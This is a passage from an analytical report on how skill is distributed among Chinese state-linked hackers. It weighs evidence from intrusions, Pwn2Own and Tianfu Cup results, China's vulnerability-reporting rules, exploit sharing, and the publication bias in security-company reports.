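It also doesn't separate elite from ordinary methods, because "exploited flaws" includes zero-days. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 had all been zero-days at some point. One of them was in SAP's business software. At least four clusters probably used it before SAP issued a fix in April, and six more used it afterwards, several of them suspected Chinese espionage groups. All of them would go under the same heading. CrowdStrike's zero-day figures also need care, because its full report says that the number of flaws attackers exploited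 before disclosure rose by 42 per cent, while its announcement of the report says that 42 per cent of flaws were exploited before disclosure.

The figures for stolen passwords are no more reliable. Part of the fall in Verizon's number comes from a change in its categories. Mandiant's category typically includes cases in which the earliest trace of the intruder is a login with a valid password, so it could include a case in which the hackers had exploited a firewall a year earlier but the records had expired. Some of Cisco's Salt Typhoon cases may have the same problem. Mandiant also leaves out investigations in which it could not identify how the intruders got in, and long espionage cases are probably overrepresented among those.

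### Great damage without great skill

Storm-0558 forged login tokens for Microsoft's email and, as far as anyone knows, read American officials' messages for about six weeks. Salt Typhoon logged in with passwords and stayed in one telephone network for three years. Its methods were less inventive than Storm-0558's, but it probably did more harm. The same was true of the Equifax theft, in which Chinese soldiers used a known flaw to take data on nearly half of all Americans.

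The value of what an intruder can steal depends little on how hard the victim is to break into. A router at the centre of a telephone network carries the traffic of many people, including some whose own phones and offices are well protected, and an intruder on that router does not have to defeat their protection. For example, a presidential candidate's staff can install every update and still depend on a telephone company that has not updated its own equipment.

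*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report commissioned by CISA in 2022, which found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecoms networks and said that outsiders could readily compromise them from anywhere in the world. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published it, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the breaches. That is possible, but the report's warnings did not closely match the Salt Typhoon attack. One concerned SS7, an old system that telephone companies use to exchange calls and messages. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not entered through SS7, although one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance.

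T-Mobile is better evidence that good defence could have limited the damage. Its staff spent months looking for suspicious activity in 2024 and found the hackers early. The head of cybersecurity, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable. Outsiders don't know how hard the hackers tried at each carrier or when they arrived, so the comparison is imperfect, but T-Mobile faced the same hackers as the other carriers and largely escaped a wider breach.

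### Simple methods as a choice

Hackers who break in by ordinary methods may be capable of harder intrusions. Using a zero-day risks exposing it, while a stolen password is easy to replace and makes the intrusion harder to attribute, because investigators find no unusual malware to compare with earlier cases. In 2025, 82 per cent of CrowdStrike's detections across all attackers involved no malware, up from 51 per cent in 2020, so a Chinese team that uses none looks like most other intruders.

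Some groups clearly choose ordinary methods even though they can use harder ones. Vanderlee gave blending in as one reason they use public malware, particularly early in an intrusion. In early 2020 APT41 attacked more than 75 of Mandiant's customers through known flaws in products from Citrix, Cisco and Zoho, although it had already done the much harder work of altering software companies' products before delivery. UNC5221 used two zero-days in one VPN product within three months in 2025 and also used known flaws. UNC3886 kept most of its zero-days for places where it had no valid password. Different people may have done the easy and the hard work, but an intrusion is still better evidence of its hackers' minimum skill than of their maximum skill.

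The argument that hackers use simple methods out of restraint can be taken too far. If every simple intrusion might reflect restraint, no intrusion could be used to identify an ordinary operator. There is direct evidence that some hackers lacked the ability to do more. i-Soon's founders privately discussed the exploits they did not have, and Li Xiaoyu could not get into a mail server until an MSS officer supplied a zero-day. Restraint also doesn't explain mistakes such as Salt Typhoon's traceable web addresses.

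The best test would be how a group responds when its simple methods fail. QTFY tried to hack NASA in 2019 but failed because NASA had installed a fix, and the published list of QTFY's activity includes no later success there. For Salt Typhoon, the closest case is T-Mobile, but SC Media's account ends with the cable being cut and doesn't mention a more sophisticated attempt afterwards.

Without a test like that, how much a simple intrusion reveals about the operators' skill depends partly on the value of the target. An agency with few excellent teams would presumably not use them on a badly defended university, so a simple intrusion there probably is the work of ordinary operators. But the phones of presidential candidates would justify sending the best team available even if the password was easy to steal, so Salt Typhoon's simple methods are an unusually poor guide to what its hackers can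 do.

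## Hacking contests and how exploits pass from researchers to operators

Hacking contests measure ability more directly than intrusions do, because everyone attacks the same products under the same rules and the organisers usually publish the results. The most prestigious contest for real products is Pwn2Own, which began in Canada in 2007. It pays people to take control of fully updated browsers, phones and operating systems, so entrants need flaws that the manufacturers have not fixed. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) found that the Chinese share of the prize money rose from 13 per cent to nearly 80 per cent in three years.

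| Pwn2Own | Chinese winnings | All winnings | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $115,000 | $850,000 | 13% |
| 2015 | $235,000 | $557,000 | 42% |
| 2016 | $315,000 | $460,000 | 68% |
| 2017 | $665,000 | $833,000 | nearly 80% |

One Chinese group, Keen Team, won the prize money in 2014. By 2017, Chinese teams took the top five places. Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, credits the 2017 result to Qihoo 360 and Tencent. Those two companies won about 73 per cent of the prize money, but a smaller company, Chaitin, also won 60,000 dollars.

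Chinese researchers also did well in bug bounties, programmes in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Between 2017 and 2023 they submitted 27 per cent of the flaws reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android programme. A few people did much of this work. Yuki Chen accounted for 68 per cent of the flaws that Qihoo's Vulcan team reported to Microsoft, and then for 62 per cent of those from Cyber Kunlun, a company Chen helped to found. Cyber Kunlun sent over 40 per cent of the Chinese reports to Microsoft between 2021 and 2023, so Chen alone accounted for about a quarter of them. Guang Gong submitted nearly all the Android flaws credited to another Qihoo team, which may have had more than 40 members.

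These figures probably understate the number of good researchers. A report may carry one person's name when several people worked on it. A source told Benincasa that large companies have many researchers but enter only a handful of contest teams, which leaves talented people out. Qihoo's reports to Microsoft fell sharply when Chen left, but several colleagues left at the same time, and the US had put Qihoo on a trade blacklist that year. Zinuo Han's move to the phone maker OPPO is better evidence that individuals matter, because OPPO's reports to Android then surged and Han wrote most of them.

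### What a contest win demonstrates

Unlike intruders, contestants know in advance which product they will face, and no defenders are watching for them. Before one Pwn2Own, Chen Liang of Keen Team spent two months shut in a rented room studying the code of Windows, Adobe Flash and Apple's Safari browser. In 2017 a Qihoo team took control of Microsoft's Edge browser and broke out of a virtual machine in 90 seconds. Finding the flaws took great expertise, but the team did not have to stay hidden afterwards or work out which of many machines held something worth stealing.

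The products that state hackers attack most also differ from the ones the champions favoured. Recorded Future, which Benincasa cites, found that over 85 per cent of the zero-days Chinese state groups are known to have used between early 2021 and mid-2023 were in internet-facing equipment such as mail servers, firewalls and VPN gateways. The Chinese winners at Pwn2Own had specialised in browsers, phones and desktop software. Some could presumably switch to firewalls, but the contest results are weak evidence that they found the flaws used in Chinese intrusions.

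Another kind of contest, capture the flag, uses puzzles and deliberately flawed programs instead of real products. Chinese teams reached every final of the best-known one, at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas, from 2013 to 2023, and a team associated with Tencent won in 2020. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has catalogued more than 120 hacking contests held in China since 2004. The contests train many people who are not skilled enough to win Pwn2Own, and many participants are students. Universities use the contests to check that students can apply what they learn, and working hackers use them to maintain skills that their jobs do not require.

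### Researchers and contracted hackers

Benincasa divides Chinese hackers roughly into two groups. The first is researchers who win contests and report flaws for rewards, often at companies that supply many flaws to the MSS. Usually no clear evidence connects them to intrusions. The second group, the hackers who appear in the i-Soon files and American indictments, breaks into networks under government contracts. In this account, the researchers find flaws, security agencies collect them, and the contracted hackers use them.

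This division of jobs does not match the difference between elite teams and ordinary operators. A contest champion who has never broken into a defended network has shown only some of the skills an elite team needs, and a contracted hacker may be very good without ever entering a contest. Benincasa says that contracted hackers' absence from contests could mean they are less skilled at attacking Apple, Google and Microsoft products, but calls the evidence for this "rather thin". People who break into foreign ministries also have good reasons to avoid the publicity of contests.

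Some people have been both researchers and operators. Tan Dailin won a contest in 2005 and later took MSS contracts. RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China’s Cyber Ecosystem* follows 40 influential hackers from the online forums of the 1990s and 2000s. Some founded security companies or ran famous research laboratories, while others, including i-Soon's Wu Haibo, led companies that broke into networks for the state. Many of those who worked for the state were friends, which affected who shared tools and staff. i-Soon also recruited through contests. It ran its own, the Anxun Cup, and in 2023 was the main sponsor of one organised by a team of DEF CON veterans.

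Other researchers refuse to attack anyone. He Qidan, who had won Pwn2Own with Tencent's Keen Lab, lost his job as head of security at the online retailer Pinduoduo, reportedly for refusing to carry out illegal hacking. Several well-known Chinese researchers publicly supported him. *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (Uren, 2024) reports that individual researchers said they wanted to improve security worldwide and were not acting out of nationalism. However, He Qidan was refusing a company, and it is unclear how many researchers would refuse an intelligence agency. Refusing to break in may also make little difference to the victims, because researchers have little control over who uses a flaw they discovered once their employer has handed it to the state.

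### Keeping flaws at home

In 2017 Qihoo's chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, called Chinese victories at foreign contests "imaginary" and argued that knowledge of flaws was a strategic asset that should stay in China. Late that year the government told Chaitin to stop entering foreign contests. Chinese teams have not competed at Pwn2Own since 2018. No one at Pwn2Own tried to break into an iPhone or Google's Pixel phone in 2022 or 2023, and Benincasa thinks the absence of Chinese specialists explains this better than any sudden improvement in the phones.

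In June 2018, China's internet regulator and the MPS issued the *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. The notice forbids giving foreign organisations information about flaws that could endanger China's national security. It also requires people who work on major state or military projects to report to the police if they enter a contest abroad. No clause forbids everyone else from going, though most accounts say that China banned its researchers from foreign contests that year. Since Chaitin's instructions came months before the notice, officials probably enforced the ban privately and wrote down only part of it.

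There is strong evidence that the government kept contest teams at home. This did not by itself give state hackers any exploits, but it removed one way foreign manufacturers had learned of flaws. The 2018 notice also requires people who find dangerous flaws at contests in China to promptly tell the police as well as the manufacturer, so every domestic contest could supply the police with flaws.

### The Tianfu Cup

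The notice also told organisers not to attract entrants with large prizes. Five months later the Tianfu Cup opened in Chengdu with a $1 million prize pool. Only Chinese teams could enter, and until 2021 nearly all the products they attacked were Western.

At the first Tianfu Cup, in November 2018, Zhao Qixun of Qihoo won 200,000 dollars for Chaos, a series of exploits that took over an iPhone. Shortly afterwards, hackers began using Chaos against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese state keeps under heavy surveillance, and continued until Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy* describes the transfer to the government as an allegation. The allegation is well supported by the exploit used, the timing and the choice of victims. But no public document records who handed the exploit to whom,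 and Zhao may not have known how others would use it.

Two events after the October 2021 contest also suggest a transfer. Hackers began attacking Microsoft's Exchange email server through a flaw newly demonstrated at the contest only three days after it ended. Three days is very little time to develop a working attack from scratch, so they probably had early access. This flaw was not one of those behind the much larger Exchange attacks earlier that year. VMware took nearly four months to fix the flaws that contestants had shown in its products, and then stated that the researchers had reported them to the Chinese government, as the law required. The statement, which VMware later withdrew, does not show that anyone used the flaws.

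i-Soon's founders believed that the ministry passed finds from the contest to Jiangsu every year and to other "strong provinces", but not to all. They were repeating what they had heard, though they were trying to get hold of the exploits themselves and had reason to find out. If they were right, some provincial offices had far better exploits than others for reasons unrelated to their staff's ability.

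Uren counted only two cases in which hackers used a flaw soon after a researcher had shown it at a contest or conference. One was the iPhone case, and the other involved supporters of democracy in Hong Kong. The Exchange flaw is a third known case. Two of the three helped the state watch people it regards as domestic enemies, so the cases are weaker evidence about espionage against foreign companies.

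Outsiders now learn less from these contests. In 2023 the Tianfu Cup added many Chinese office programs to its targets, although the top prizes were still for Western ones. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that contests had also begun to include Chinese cars and phones, in line with the policy of replacing foreign technology. The Tianfu Cup then paused for two years. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* reports that it returned on 29 and 30 January 2026, organised by the MPS. According to VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*, the prize pool shrank to a million yuan (about 140,000 dollars), and the organisers published no results.

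The 2026 targets reportedly included the iPhone 17, firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and software for running AI models, such as Ollama. One new category rewarded people for reproducing known flaws. This skill is less prestigious than finding new flaws but probably more useful to ordinary operators, who need exploits that work reliably on unpatched systems. The MPS's open involvement makes it more likely that the state collects the results, but the secrecy makes it harder to check how the state uses them.

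### The 2021 reporting rule

The state can also learn of researchers' finds outside contests. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand* that the internet regulator, the MPS and the industry ministry published rules in July 2021 on handling software flaws. The rules took effect that September and require companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a fix exists.

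The duty to report flaws to the ministry falls on organisations doing business in China, according to the corrected version of Benincasa's second study in War on the Rocks. The study originally said that the duty applied to every Chinese researcher, as many summaries do. The Atlantic Council is more specific and refers to "network product providers". The rule may therefore not oblige an independent researcher who finds a flaw in an American firewall to report it. Researchers at large companies have less freedom, since their employers depend on good relations with the state.

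The Log4j case shows the pressure on companies. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, discovered a severe flaw in this widely used software and told Apache, the organisation that maintains it. Chinese officials learned of the flaw later than they wanted, and the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, although Chen had done what security researchers normally consider responsible.

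The rule does not mention intelligence agencies. Cary told The Record that it was as if the United States had ordered researchers to report flaws to CISA and then told the CIA and NSA to become partners in CISA's database. Cary and Del Rosso traced how information from the industry ministry's platform becomes available to organisations connected with the MSS and the PLA. The legal duty to report and the organisational links are well documented, but it is an inference that operators use the reported flaws, because nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from the platform to an intrusion.

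Chinese researchers kept reporting flaws to Western manufacturers. Their reports to Microsoft rose from an average of 18 a month in 2017–2020 to 22 in 2021–2023, and reports to Android stayed at about 19. Benincasa concludes that researchers probably report the same flaws to both the manufacturer and the state. If so, the state often learns of a flaw weeks or months before the manufacturer fixes it, but the advantage is temporary. That can still be long enough to exploit the flaw. VMware needed nearly four months to issue a fix, and anyone who had received the details at the start could have used them throughout that time.

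According to Mandiant, Chinese state groups nearly doubled their use of zero-days between 2020 and 2022 and used more than any other country's hackers. The rule may have contributed, but the period began well before it took effect, and defenders were also getting better at detecting zero-days.

### The ministry's own database

The MSS also runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security, in which i-Soon held the lowest partner rank. Companies join voluntarily, and their rank depends partly on how many flaws they supply. Cary and Del Rosso identified 151 partners, whose minimum contributions add up to 1,955 flaws, at least 141 of them critical. Only 29 companies hold the top rank. They include Qihoo 360, Tencent, Cyber Kunlun and Ant Group, whose researchers have won several of the prizes described above. More than half of the top-ranked companies also help organise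 or sponsor contests.

Partners send flaws directly to an intelligence service, so this path from the champions to the MSS has fewer gaps than the one through the industry ministry. The evidence that the MSS keeps some flaws for its own hackers comes from Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*. They had already found that the Chinese database generally published flaws faster than its American counterpart. They then studied the exceptions, which suggested that the MSS had a larger role in publication than previously known. Recorded Future, where both worked, reported in 2018 that China had altered the database's records to conceal this influence. A slow bureaucracy would explain some late entries, but it would have little reason to change the records afterwards.

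One case may connect a partner's discovery to an intrusion. In 2018, APT40 used a critical flaw about a month before it was published. Qihoo 360 had discovered the flaw, and Kozy raised the case in testimony to Congress's advisory commission. Qihoo may have reported the flaw to the MSS, which then passed it to its hackers in Hainan. But Qihoo also sells antivirus software to a huge number of customers, and antivirus companies often discover flaws by catching somebody using them, so the hackers may have had the exploit first.

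### Private sale

Researchers and contractors also trade exploits without going through a state database. i-Soon paid a competitor for each use of a flaw in a messaging service, and QTFY's members bought and sold exploits. *The Pangu Team* (Benincasa, 2025) describes Pangu as part of i-Soon's "Exploit-Sharing Network". Pangu, one of China's best research teams, won 300,000 dollars at the 2021 Tianfu Cup for taking over an iPhone through a single click on a link. i-Soon could find almost no exploits of its own, and its contact with Pangu evidently did not give it everything it wanted.

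Exploits pass from researchers to operators through personal contacts and middlemen. Bernsen, Sherman and Patja (2025) discuss Bernsen's research on how the American and Chinese governments buy exploits and how much middlemen add to the price. Benincasa found that Chinese companies tend to pay much less for exploits than foreign ones. A researcher who only wants money may therefore prefer to sell abroad or report the flaw to the manufacturer for a reward, although the researcher's employer can take up to half of that reward.

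There is better evidence for private sales than for most of the official channels, because it includes the traders' own messages. But it gives little idea of how many exploits are sold this way. Leaked files come from companies that had to buy exploits, and a team that finds and uses software flaws itself would leave no record of a purchase.

### The Exchange attacks of 2021

In early January 2021, hackers started using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange to read the email of selected organisations. At about the same time, a Taiwanese researcher independently reported the main flaws to Microsoft. The attacks remained fairly quiet for almost two months. Several more groups joined in during the last days of February, and the number of attackers grew much further after Microsoft released a fix on 2 March. Vanderlee counted at least five sets of Chinese activity that used the same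 zero-days. They included groups with quite different habits, and Xu Zewei is accused of belonging to one of them.

Once a manufacturer has published a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out the flaw. Hackers who attacked Exchange in the middle of March could have done this, but those who attacked in February, before the fix, must have received the exploit or its details from somebody. They may have shared a supplier, or one group may have passed the exploit to the others when a fix was approaching and it was about to lose its value.

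Another possibility is a leak from a Microsoft programme that gives security companies, some of them Chinese, advance notice of flaws so that they can update their products. Microsoft investigated this but never published a conclusion.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

The SharePoint case began outside China, at a Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2025, where a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a way to take over SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July, but they were incomplete, and attackers found ways around them. Within two weeks hackers had broken into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft named three groups based in China. Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon largely correspond to APT27 and APT31, while the third, Storm-2603, also installed ransomware.

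Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, a day before it released the fixes. A leak from its advance-notice programme would explain the timing. In August Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries where companies must report flaws to the government, including China. It evidently considered the risk serious, but it did not announce finding a leak.

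Most of the later attacks need no such explanation. The fixes showed where to look for the flaw, and by the middle of July other researchers had announced that they could reproduce the attack. Three groups that used the same flaw in the third week of July may not have shared a supplier. The SharePoint attacks are therefore much weaker evidence of organised sharing than the Exchange attacks, although the two look similar to the victims.

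### Sophos and Guan Tianfeng

Sophos is one of the few companies to have watched exploits under development. After tracing the April 2020 attack to Chengdu, its analysts installed monitoring software on devices there that the attackers seemed to be using for tests. Some of the devices belonged to a research institute of Sichuan Silence, a local company. The monitoring let Sophos see some exploits before it found them on customers' firewalls, and provided the evidence for its conclusion that researchers in Sichuan had supplied several state-backed groups. Sophos published the full account, *Pacific Rim*, in October 2024.

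In December 2024 American prosecutors charged Guan Tianfeng, a researcher at Sichuan Silence, with developing and testing the exploit used in April 2020. The exploit reached about 81,000 firewalls worldwide. The hackers installed malware that stole usernames and passwords, and they tried to make it encrypt victims' computers if anyone attempted to remove it. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Guan and the company the same day, and described Sichuan Silence as a government contractor whose main customers were intelligence services.

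The Treasury also said that Guan had competed for Sichuan Silence in hacking tournaments and had posted newly discovered zero-days on forums. If this is right, Guan belonged to both of Benincasa's groups, and the company did research, entered contests and carried out intrusions. No court has tested the charges because Guan remains outside US custody. But Sophos had reached similar conclusions about the company from technical evidence, so this is the best-documented case of a researcher's exploit being used in an attack.

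In March 2022 someone reported a serious firewall flaw to Sophos through its bug bounty programme. Sophos paid a reward, then discovered that hackers were already using the flaw against organisations in South Asia. It suspected that the person was connected to the hackers. An exploit that is close to discovery is worth little to an intruder, so reporting it at that point would be a way to earn money from it twice.

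Groups that receive an exploit sometimes use it on a large scale. Uren recounts that Dutch military intelligence reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had infected 14,000 Fortinet firewalls during the two months or more before the manufacturer announced the flaw. The total later passed 20,000. Once somebody has written a reliable exploit, infecting so many devices is largely a matter of automation, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how many skilled people took part.

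### Shared malware

Once an exploit has given operators access to a system, they need malware to control it. Chinese groups have shared such malware for well over a decade. PlugX, an older remote-control program, has circulated so widely that finding it barely narrows down who broke in. ShadowPad, its more advanced successor, has a core program to which operators can add plug-ins that record keystrokes, take screenshots or copy files. Its developers have already done the difficult work of disguising the program and encrypting its messages.

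SentinelOne reported in 2021 that ShadowPad's sellers appeared to offer its plug-ins separately, and that some groups stopped writing their own backdoors after they got ShadowPad. This makes it harder to judge a group's skill from its malware. A weak group may use a program it could not have written, and a group that once wrote good malware may have stopped because buying was cheaper. BRICKSTORM poses the same problem because several clusters use it and may share a developer.

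Operators still have to decide where to install the malware and when to keep quiet. Those who use it carelessly endanger everyone else who has it, because once a security company has a sample from one intrusion, it can search all its customers' systems for similar files. A developer who wants to protect an expensive program therefore has a reason to limit who can buy it.

### Relay networks

Relay networks spare operators the work of hiding their location, just as shared malware spares them the work of programming. As with QTRouter, the operator picks an exit near the victim, because security software is less likely to block traffic from a household in the victim's country than from a server in China.

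Mandiant reported in 2024 that contractors maintain such networks and let several espionage groups use them at once. Devices join and leave so quickly that an address may belong to a network for only about a month, so lists of blocked addresses soon go out of date. Because groups share the networks, an analyst who finds the same address in two intrusions can no longer assume that one team carried out both.

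Some suppliers offer several of these abilities together, so a customer with modest skills could learn to hack, hide and attack known flaws with one company's help. RUSI reports that Integrity Technology Group, whose founder was one of the 40 early hackers, holds about a fifth of China's market for cybersecurity training. In September 2024 the FBI took control of a network the company ran, made up of more than 200,000 hijacked devices. The Justice Department says customers could log in to an application, choose infected devices and send them commands from a menu, using a tool called "vulnerability-arsenal".

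Relay networks do not hide what operators do after they log in. An account that suddenly downloads a whole archive looks odd wherever the connection comes from, and the timing of activity still shows when operators work only during Chinese office hours. When operators share a network, many lose their cover at once if investigators seize the servers that control it. A team with its own small network avoids that risk but has to find and maintain the devices itself.

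## How skill is distributed, and how far the evidence can show it

Leaked files, court documents, incident reports and contest results each cover a different, non-random sample of China's hackers. In the table, "too low" means the evidence makes Chinese state hackers as a whole look less skilled than they are.

| Evidence | Whom it covers | Abilities it measures best | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
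| Leaked company files | Contractors with poor security or unhappy staff, and their customers | Building tools; finding flaws, or having to buy them | Too low, because careful companies rarely leak, although sales material exaggerates |
| Court documents | Soldiers, officers and contractors whom US investigators could identify | Hiding one's identity | Too low, because careless hackers are easier to identify and prosecutors may leave out the best techniques |
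| Incident reports | Intruders whom somebody noticed, mostly unnamed | Building tools, staying hidden, keeping access | Mixed, because the best-hidden intrusions are missing but companies like to publish impressive ones |
| Contest results | Researchers who compete in public | Finding flaws | Too high, because the results record winners and most operators never enter |

These errors do not cancel out, because the rows mostly describe different people. Few groups appear in more than two rows. i-Soon, Chengdu 404 and Sichuan Silence each appear in three, but all are companies, and analysts cannot cross-check any military or MSS unit as thoroughly.

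### Agreement and conflict

All four kinds of evidence show wide variation in skill and suggest that a small number of people find most of the valuable flaws. Qihoo 360 had at least 19 research teams, but Benincasa found that only a handful stood out in bug bounties. Contest and bounty figures might exaggerate this concentration, since many good researchers never take part. But i-Soon's chats also point to concentration, because they show that the company had to get its exploits from others. This agreement is more convincing because the chats have different faults from the contest and bounty figures.

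Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, compared how the United States and China obtain exploits and interviewed about 30 people from exploit companies, governments and security research. Some estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, but only a few hundred can do it well.

The evidence conflicts most sharply on i-Soon, whose staff thought poorly of the company despite its long list of victims. In January 2022 its founders compared it with Huawei and Qi An Xin, saying "they've got 10,000 people, and we have a team of 100". The U.S. Department of Justice called i-Soon "a key player" in Chinese hacking for hire and put its 2021 revenue at tens of millions of dollars. i-Soon's chief executive had claimed less than 10 million.

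The founders had compared i-Soon with giants, while the prosecutors had reason to stress how much business the defendants did. Revenue is also weak evidence of skill, because a company can earn a lot from badly protected mailboxes. Better evidence comes from the chats for what i-Soon's staff could do by themselves, and from the confirmed victims for what its customers received.

### Why published cases give the wrong proportions

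Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 hacking teams, of which 10 are elite. Defenders detect 15 per cent of the elite teams and 60 per cent of the ordinary ones. Analysts then publish half of the detected elite cases, because these are interesting, and a tenth of the rest. Where these rates produce a fraction of a team, it is an average.

| | Elite teams | Ordinary teams | Elite share |
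|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Teams that defenders detect | 1.5 | 54 | 2.7% |
| Teams in published reports | 0.75 | 5.4 | about 12% |

The true ratio is 10 elite teams to 90 ordinary ones. An elite team is a quarter as likely as an ordinary one to be among the detected cases, so someone who saw every detected case would think elite teams were much rarer than they are. But a detected elite team is five times as likely as a detected ordinary one to appear in a published report. Together, the two biases multiply the true ratio by 1.25, making it 12.5 to 90. Someone who read only the published reports would therefore conclude that 12 per cent of teams are elite, which is close to the truth only because the biases happen to nearly cancel.

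A reader who sees only the published 12 per cent cannot work out the true share of elite teams without knowing the detection rates for both elite and ordinary teams. If defenders detected 5 per cent of elite teams, 25 of the 100 teams would have to be elite to produce the same published share. If they detected 30 per cent, about five would be enough.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If better monitoring doubled the detection rate for elite teams from 15 to 30 per cent, their share of published cases would rise from 12 to nearly 22 per cent. Commentators might conclude that Chinese hackers had become much more skilled, even though nobody's skill had changed.

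There is good evidence that security companies prefer to publish impressive cases. *A tale of two cybers* examined 629 reports that these companies released between 2009 and 2018. A company researcher interviewed for the study said a case needed "something unique", such as a zero-day, to become a public report. Only 13 per cent of the reports discussed attacks on civil society, which includes activists, charities and journalists, whom hackers can often reach with simple methods.

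The same preference affects how individual groups look. In one phishing campaign by APT28, a group in Russian military intelligence, 36 per cent of the targets belonged to civil society, but only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned such targets. Most reports therefore left out some of the group's simplest work. The study measured the neglect of certain victims, not of unskilled hackers, so it supports the direction of the bias in the example but not its size.

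The detection rate is a worse problem because nobody can count intrusions that no one noticed, whereas security companies could at least count the cases they decided not to publish. Larger collections of reports do not help. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), a study of the techniques in many published reports, acknowledges that hackers may have used other techniques that went undetected.

The example is also too generous in assuming that analysts always recognise an elite team, since stolen passwords and borrowed zero-days can mislead them.

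### Three possible shapes

If the two-tier claim is right, most teams should be either strong in nearly all five abilities or weak in nearly all of them.

If skill instead followed a continuum with a long upper tail, there would be many middling groups, fewer good ones and very few excellent ones, with no obvious point at which to separate elite groups from ordinary ones.

If hacking is a division of labour, most people are good at one thing, and a team is strong if it has access to the right specialists. Groups with quite different habits should then use some of the same exploits and malware. Quality should also change abruptly between stages of an operation, for instance when operators break in with an excellent exploit but work clumsily once inside.

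A small elite is not by itself evidence of two tiers, because a team needs several abilities at once to count as elite. In another invented example, each of 243 teams has a one-in-three chance of being good at each of the five abilities, independently of the others. On average, one team would be good at all five, 10 at four, 40 at three, 160 at one or two, and 32 at none. The top team would look very different from the bottom 32, although there are teams at every level in between. Real abilities probably help each other, so the top group would be larger than in this example.

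The known cases fit the two-tier claim badly. i-Soon, QTFY, APT40, Salt Typhoon and the team that attacked Sophos' firewalls were each good at some things and poor or unproven at others. Even Storm-0558, with its rare knowledge of login systems, used servers in 2023 that were fairly easy to identify. A supporter of the claim could reply that threat clusters are not teams, so if an excellent supplier sells to mediocre operators, analysts may see one middling group instead of two very different ones. That is a fair point, but the supplier and the operators would then be part of a division of labour.

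#### Specialists and their customers

The evidence for a division of labour is strongest for finding flaws. According to Bernsen's interviewees, an exploit for a widely used product now takes six to 18 months of full-time work, up from days or weeks in the early 2000s. Attackers also often need to chain several exploits to take control of a modern device. Researchers have therefore specialised, often in a single product. A team that wants to break into phones, mail servers and firewalls would need several such specialists, so it is cheaper to get some of the exploits from outside. These figures apply to difficult targets, not to ones like the Dell backup product with its fixed password.

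Teams also share tools. Merrigan, in *Blurred Lines Between State and Non-State Actors*, describes the "Winnti umbrella", a set of Chinese teams that work separately and differ in expertise but share methods and some infrastructure.

One of Bernsen's findings suggests something closer to two tiers. A few "A-teams" reportedly get zero-days early. Once defenders discover a flaw, the government lets other groups use it, down to the "D-teams". This would explain why hackers sometimes use a fairly new exploit on an easy target. But the letters indicate who gets an exploit first, which could depend on trust or connections as well as skill.

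The evidence for this system is also weaker than it seems. Bernsen cites three interviews for it. One was with Dakota Cary, who had given Handler much the same account of the Exchange attacks in 2023, so the two publications are not independent. The Exchange attacks do fit the description, since the number of groups using the flaws grew in stages.

Using an exploit that someone else found first can also take skill. Before a leak of NSA hacking tools in 2017, a Chinese group was already using a flaw that those tools exploited. Bernsen writes that an elite Chinese team may have found the same flaw, or the group may have caught the NSA's exploit in use and worked out how to reproduce it. Reproducing the exploit would not count as finding an unknown flaw, but few ordinary operators could do it.

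#### What operators cannot buy

A division of labour explains less about what happens after the break-in, when operators have to rely on their own judgement. At that stage, the cases range from i-Soon's carelessness to the patience of the BRICKSTORM hackers, with Salt Typhoon's mixed record in between. No gap is visible in that range, but too few cases are well documented to rule one out.

The evidence suggests that specialists supply many of the exploits and tools, while the operators who use them range gradually from poor to excellent. A few teams may be elite because they include both specialists and operators.

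Analysts could test whether groups depend on a shared supplier to hide their activity by watching what happens when that supplier fails. For example, after the US government shut down QTFY's platforms in August 2026, some customers should have become noticeably worse at hiding if they had relied mainly on the platforms to do it. A customer that continued as before would either be more skilled than its use of a rented service suggested or have quickly found another supplier.

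### A comparison with the United States

Much of this pattern also exists outside China. People who can write good exploits are scarce worldwide, and the US government also buys exploits from small research companies, often through large defence contractors. After the i-Soon leak, Bernsen suggested that China's hired hackers had more in common with foreign spyware companies than people had expected. One such company, NSO Group of Israel, sells finished hacking systems to governments that could not build their own, so it too may be far more skilled than its customers.

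Governments differ more clearly in how they use what they buy. American companies usually supply the exploits and leave the intrusions to government staff, while Chinese contractors often do both. Bernsen also found that American agencies value stealth highly and may test an exploit repeatedly for reliability before using it. Chinese officials face few consequences when foreigners identify their hackers, so they have less reason to abandon an exploit that defenders have discovered. They can give it to more teams and use it against anyone who has not installed the fix.

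These habits would produce a lot of visible, ordinary hacking from China even if the best teams in both countries were equally good. Skill among Chinese operators may therefore look more uneven partly because Chinese agencies are more willing to let weak ones take part.

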